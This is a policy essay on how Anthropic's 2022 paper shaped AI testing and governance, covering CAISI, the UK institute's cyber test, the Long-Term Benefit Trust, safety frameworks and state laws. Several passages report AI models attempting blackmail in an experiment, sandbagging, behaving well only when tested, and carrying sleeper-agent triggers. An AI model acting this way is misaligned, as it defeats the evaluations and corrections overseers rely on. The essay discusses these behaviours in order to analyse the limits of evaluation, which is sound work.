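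The memo cites the 2022 paper for the claim that harmful behaviour can emerge unpredictably and come to light only after release. This links the paper directly to a specific request, though the request is Anthropic's own advocacy. In an accompanying post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), Anthropic called the idea "shovel ready" and contrasted it with calls for new regulators or a pause in AI development. It described better measurement as a complement to other policies, but this was also among the least demanding policies for an AI developer.

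NIST has since gained a testing centre, originally called the US AI Safety Institute and later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark asked a House committee in June to invest in federal testing through CAISI, but named no sum. He wanted the testing to cover threats to national security and problems such as a model that attempted blackmail in an experiment. He also wanted some evaluations kept secret so that developers could not train for them. Public tests had suggested that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was approaching the frontier, while Anthropic's private tests placed it about six months behind. Secrecy was a sensible change from the open tools of 2022, though it prevents outsiders from checking the tests.

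CAISI has struggled since then. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that the House science committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Congress had not yet done either. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), director Chris Fall resigned a month later, after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre in November as a tiny office that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

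Some work continues through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a different abbreviation for the centre, reports that Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks that October. But an office that does not publish its findings can hardly run the public leaderboard that Anthropic had in mind.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, still publishes detailed results. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm, and the national cyber agency reviewed the design.

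### A test that fell at once

Two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network, the first time they tried. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

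A change from no successes to nothing but successes looks abrupt, but it may also illustrate the argument about scoring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September assessment by the security firm Irregular, found much smaller differences on individual tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. As an invented example, if a break-in takes 20 steps, a model that completes each step 85% of the time will succeed in about 4% of attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will succeed in about 82%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore turn near-constant failure into regular success.

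Irregular nevertheless concluded that the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. The institute's network was hardened, and the same model broke into it. The two results may be compatible, given the missing defenders and the extra access, but anyone relying on the September result might have underestimated the model. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability under those conditions, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a different setup or a larger budget might have led to success.

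The UK test succeeded at detection. The institute examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its release, and the results supported OpenAI's decision to place both models at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI had already said in August that it could not rule out that level for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. But these warnings came from testing a model that already existed. Nobody had forecast before training that this generation would be able to do it, and the institute's guess about how long the test would last was wrong.

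### Saturated tests, hidden behaviour and access

Once every strong model passes a test, the test can no longer distinguish between them. The institute can build a harder network, but if each one takes five months to build and a model beats it the first time it is used, the testers will spend most of their time without a test hard enough for the strongest models. Independent checks of ordinary benchmarks are also slow. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) finds that developers report most frontier scores, and that outside verification follows weeks or months after release.

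Searching evaluations should suffer less from saturation because their questions can change, but they are still vulnerable to a model that detects a test and behaves differently during it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes between testing whether a model has a dangerous ability and testing whether it tends to use it. A model that deliberately underperforms could hide an ability from the first kind of test, and one that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the second. In his 2025 testimony, Clark cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour appears only on a particular cue, as evidence that some risks are difficult to test for. He concluded that the public also needs to be able to trust developers, although independent testing is meant to reduce the need for that trust.

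(The 2023 paper cites the Anthropic paper in its opening argument about unforeseen abilities. Clark was one of its authors too, so it is weak evidence of wider influence.)

Testers also depend on developers for access. The British institute could examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off only because OpenAI supplied one. When the non-profit Alignment Research Center audited Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic had to provide full-time technical help. Anthropic later thought the auditors would have found more if they had shared their methods with the company, but auditors normally withhold such details so that the developer can't prepare for the test.

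A government tester may have no power to act on what it finds. Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement with NIST in August 2024, and Clark told the House committee that the company kept "full autonomy" over when and whether to release its models.

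## Company oversight, shared norms and law

The paper's governance recommendation concerns who should be able to act when a test reveals something dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues said it would apply "if the capabilities and resource-intensiveness of models scale further", and both soon did.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" recommends that companies experiment with an outside body that could censure them publicly, or with board members from civil society or academia. It also recommends that developers agree on best practices and seek outside comment. Governments should monitor deployed systems and support auditors, who would examine both the models and how companies build them.

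Soft regulation would come first, and legislators could later turn voluntary practices into law. They would not have to invent rules for a technology that few of them have worked with. But companies would set the initial rules, and the paper does not specify how long the voluntary stage should last or who decides that it has failed.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried the board proposal itself. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which it published in 2023, describes an independent body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. An earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in investment documents from 2021. Anthropic's 2022 paper therefore recommended something close to the company's own plan without mentioning that plan. Because the plan came first, the trust can't count as an effect of the paper.

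Anthropic created the trust because of externalities, the effects a business has on people who never made a deal with it. Customers and suppliers can bargain over what AI does to them, but the general public cannot. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. Ordinarily, though, only stockholders can elect or remove those directors. Anthropic intended the trust to be a stockholder with different interests, which would matter mainly in extreme cases, such as deciding whether to test a model for catastrophic risks when a rival was about to release one.

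The trust holds a special Class T share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a board majority in April 2026. One of them resigned in May. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie.

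Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four sitting trustees and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Of the first five trustees, only Shah remains. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that another trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who might later take a job at the company is less detached from it than the rule against financial stakes implies.

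The trustees resemble the outsiders the paper described, but they don't sit on the board. The directors they have chosen include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. None was chosen to represent a university or a civil society group. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, where a dispute over a dangerous model would probably begin.

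The trust also has no stated role as a public critic. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to the company's share filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They receive advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and they can advise. If the company ignores their advice, their main remedy is to change the directors.

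### Who can override the trust

Because Anthropic considered its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment, it allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic was not yet ready to recommend the trust to other companies. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes the trust as the company's main innovation, a way to fine-tune the ordinary public benefit corporation.

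Anthropic did not say how large the supermajorities were. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that without this figure, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a few large investors could reach the threshold together, the trust would have only the power they allowed it. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal article in German, still described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed.

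Four days later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the structure for its public share sale. The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders received one new share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The share lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the sale, mostly in non-voting shares.

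The final prospectus in November kept this division. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval, and that the trustees choose their own successors after notifying the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Nasdaq would normally require its members to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

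Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, the trust is now less vulnerable to outside investors than critics feared in 2024, but more vulnerable to the people it was supposed to check. It would matter more if the founders left.

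The trust still has some value. Most companies have nothing like it, and Fortune (2026) describes a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though without resolving the tension between mission and profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Experts in that article also note that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society. The part of the 2022 proposal that Anthropic did not adopt, an outside body with the power of public censure, would have reduced that leeway.

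### Promises among competitors

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to agree on safety practices and share research. It is close to the standards organisation described in the paper, but its members are the developers, so independent review has to come from elsewhere.

That same month, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and publish what their systems could and could not do. More companies signed later. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights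 was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may do more than they disclose, particularly about security, but outsiders have little reason to rely on promises they cannot check.

Companies' safety frameworks were more specific. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to add matching safeguards if tests showed that a model had reached a given level of dangerous ability, and to pause if it couldn't add them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one.

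In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were advancing rapidly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took the same position in the October share filing, saying it would admit embedded evaluators but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

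This argument has some merit. If one of several similar companies stops, the others may reach the same abilities only slightly later, and the most cautious company loses its influence over how they do it. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause is only useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one as those reasons were becoming clear.

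On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The paper had recommended this kind of public censure, but the signatories had no formal standing and the company was free to ignore them.

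Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay showed that the company could still slow down alone, even though it no longer promised to. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This small effect supports Kaplan's position, but it also supports rules that bind every developer at once.

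### From frameworks to statutes

State legislators have since made several of these voluntary practices compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 300 times as many as training GPT-3 took. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which is close to the paper's first recommendation.

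New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

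Companies wrote frameworks, other companies copied them, and a legislature made them mandatory. This is nearly the path from soft to hard regulation that "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" described. The California law, SB 53, also shows the limits of this method, because each developer still decides what its framework contains. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It requires a company that makes such a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but not to get anyone's permission.

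Of the measures in these laws, incident reports come closest to the government monitoring that the paper recommended, but they depend on developers noticing and reporting their own failures. The paper recommended that governments measure the abilities of deployed systems directly, which is the job of the underpowered federal testing centre. Illinois's audits go further than incident reports because they require outside review, though the state will have to find auditors who understand frontier models and don't depend on developers for their income.

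Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three leading proposals on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which amounts to licensing, a measure the 2022 paper did not include. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

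### Compute as a legal trigger

California's figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from the October 2023 executive order that also launched the NAIRR pilot. The order required developers to report training runs above that size until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

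Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, objected to fixed compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, as better data and methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer when it answers, and a count of training operations misses much of this. A fixed threshold would therefore catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

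Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy but argued that a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. They would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, then use evaluations to determine what safeguards each one needs.

The 2022 paper partly supports both sides. Its scaling laws explain why compute is a reasonable guide to a model's general ability, but it also shows that specific abilities can appear abruptly, which makes compute a poor guide to any particular danger. That favours Heim and Koessler's limited use of thresholds. California adopted roughly this approach, since exceeding its threshold leads to disclosure rather than a ban. Such thresholds do not address small models that turn out to be dangerous.

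### What others concluded from the paper

Advocates of regulation made more use of the paper's warning about unforeseen abilities than of its governance advice. Markus Anderljung cited the warning in GovAI's 2022 submission on academic compute to argue for stricter review of large projects. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek, Hooker and colleagues, starts from the same premise that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. It adds that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release and that abilities spread quickly once they exist.

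Their conclusion is much firmer than Anthropic's. They call self-regulation an important first step but insist that governments will have to intervene. They propose safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licences to develop or deploy frontier models. People who are equally uncertain about what models can do may therefore favour either voluntary experiments or licensing, depending on how much harm they expect before the experiments produce results.

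Anderljung's submission counts as independent citation under the three grades of evidence, though it concerned the NAIRR and not the regulation of companies. The British government's 2023 discussion paper only resembles the advice in "Predictability and Surprise". California's SB 53 counts as advocacy because Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. The Illinois audits also resemble the paper's advice, but Ganguli and colleagues cited earlier work on auditing.

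### Whose interests the order served

A developer that recommends voluntary practice first stands to benefit, because it avoids binding rules while it grows and its own practices may become the legal standard. SB 53 suits Anthropic because the company had already been publishing a framework for two years before the law required one.

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls for best practices to become standards and legislation, and for governments to support auditing. A company trying only to avoid regulation had no need to write that. The heaviest duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so these laws don't fit the usual suspicion that large companies want rules in order to burden small ones.

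Anthropic's conduct over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, is better evidence than either text. The bill would have let the state act against a developer for inadequate precautions before any disaster happened. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and to drop a planned state agency for frontier models. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill.

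Anthropic was thus more willing to accept regulation than its main rival, but it still worked to weaken the part that would have constrained it most. The charge of self-interest is persuasive about the strength and timing of the rules the company favoured, but less so about whether it wanted rules at all. Timing matters because the first audits under Illinois's law will come six years after the paper asked governments to help build an auditing profession.
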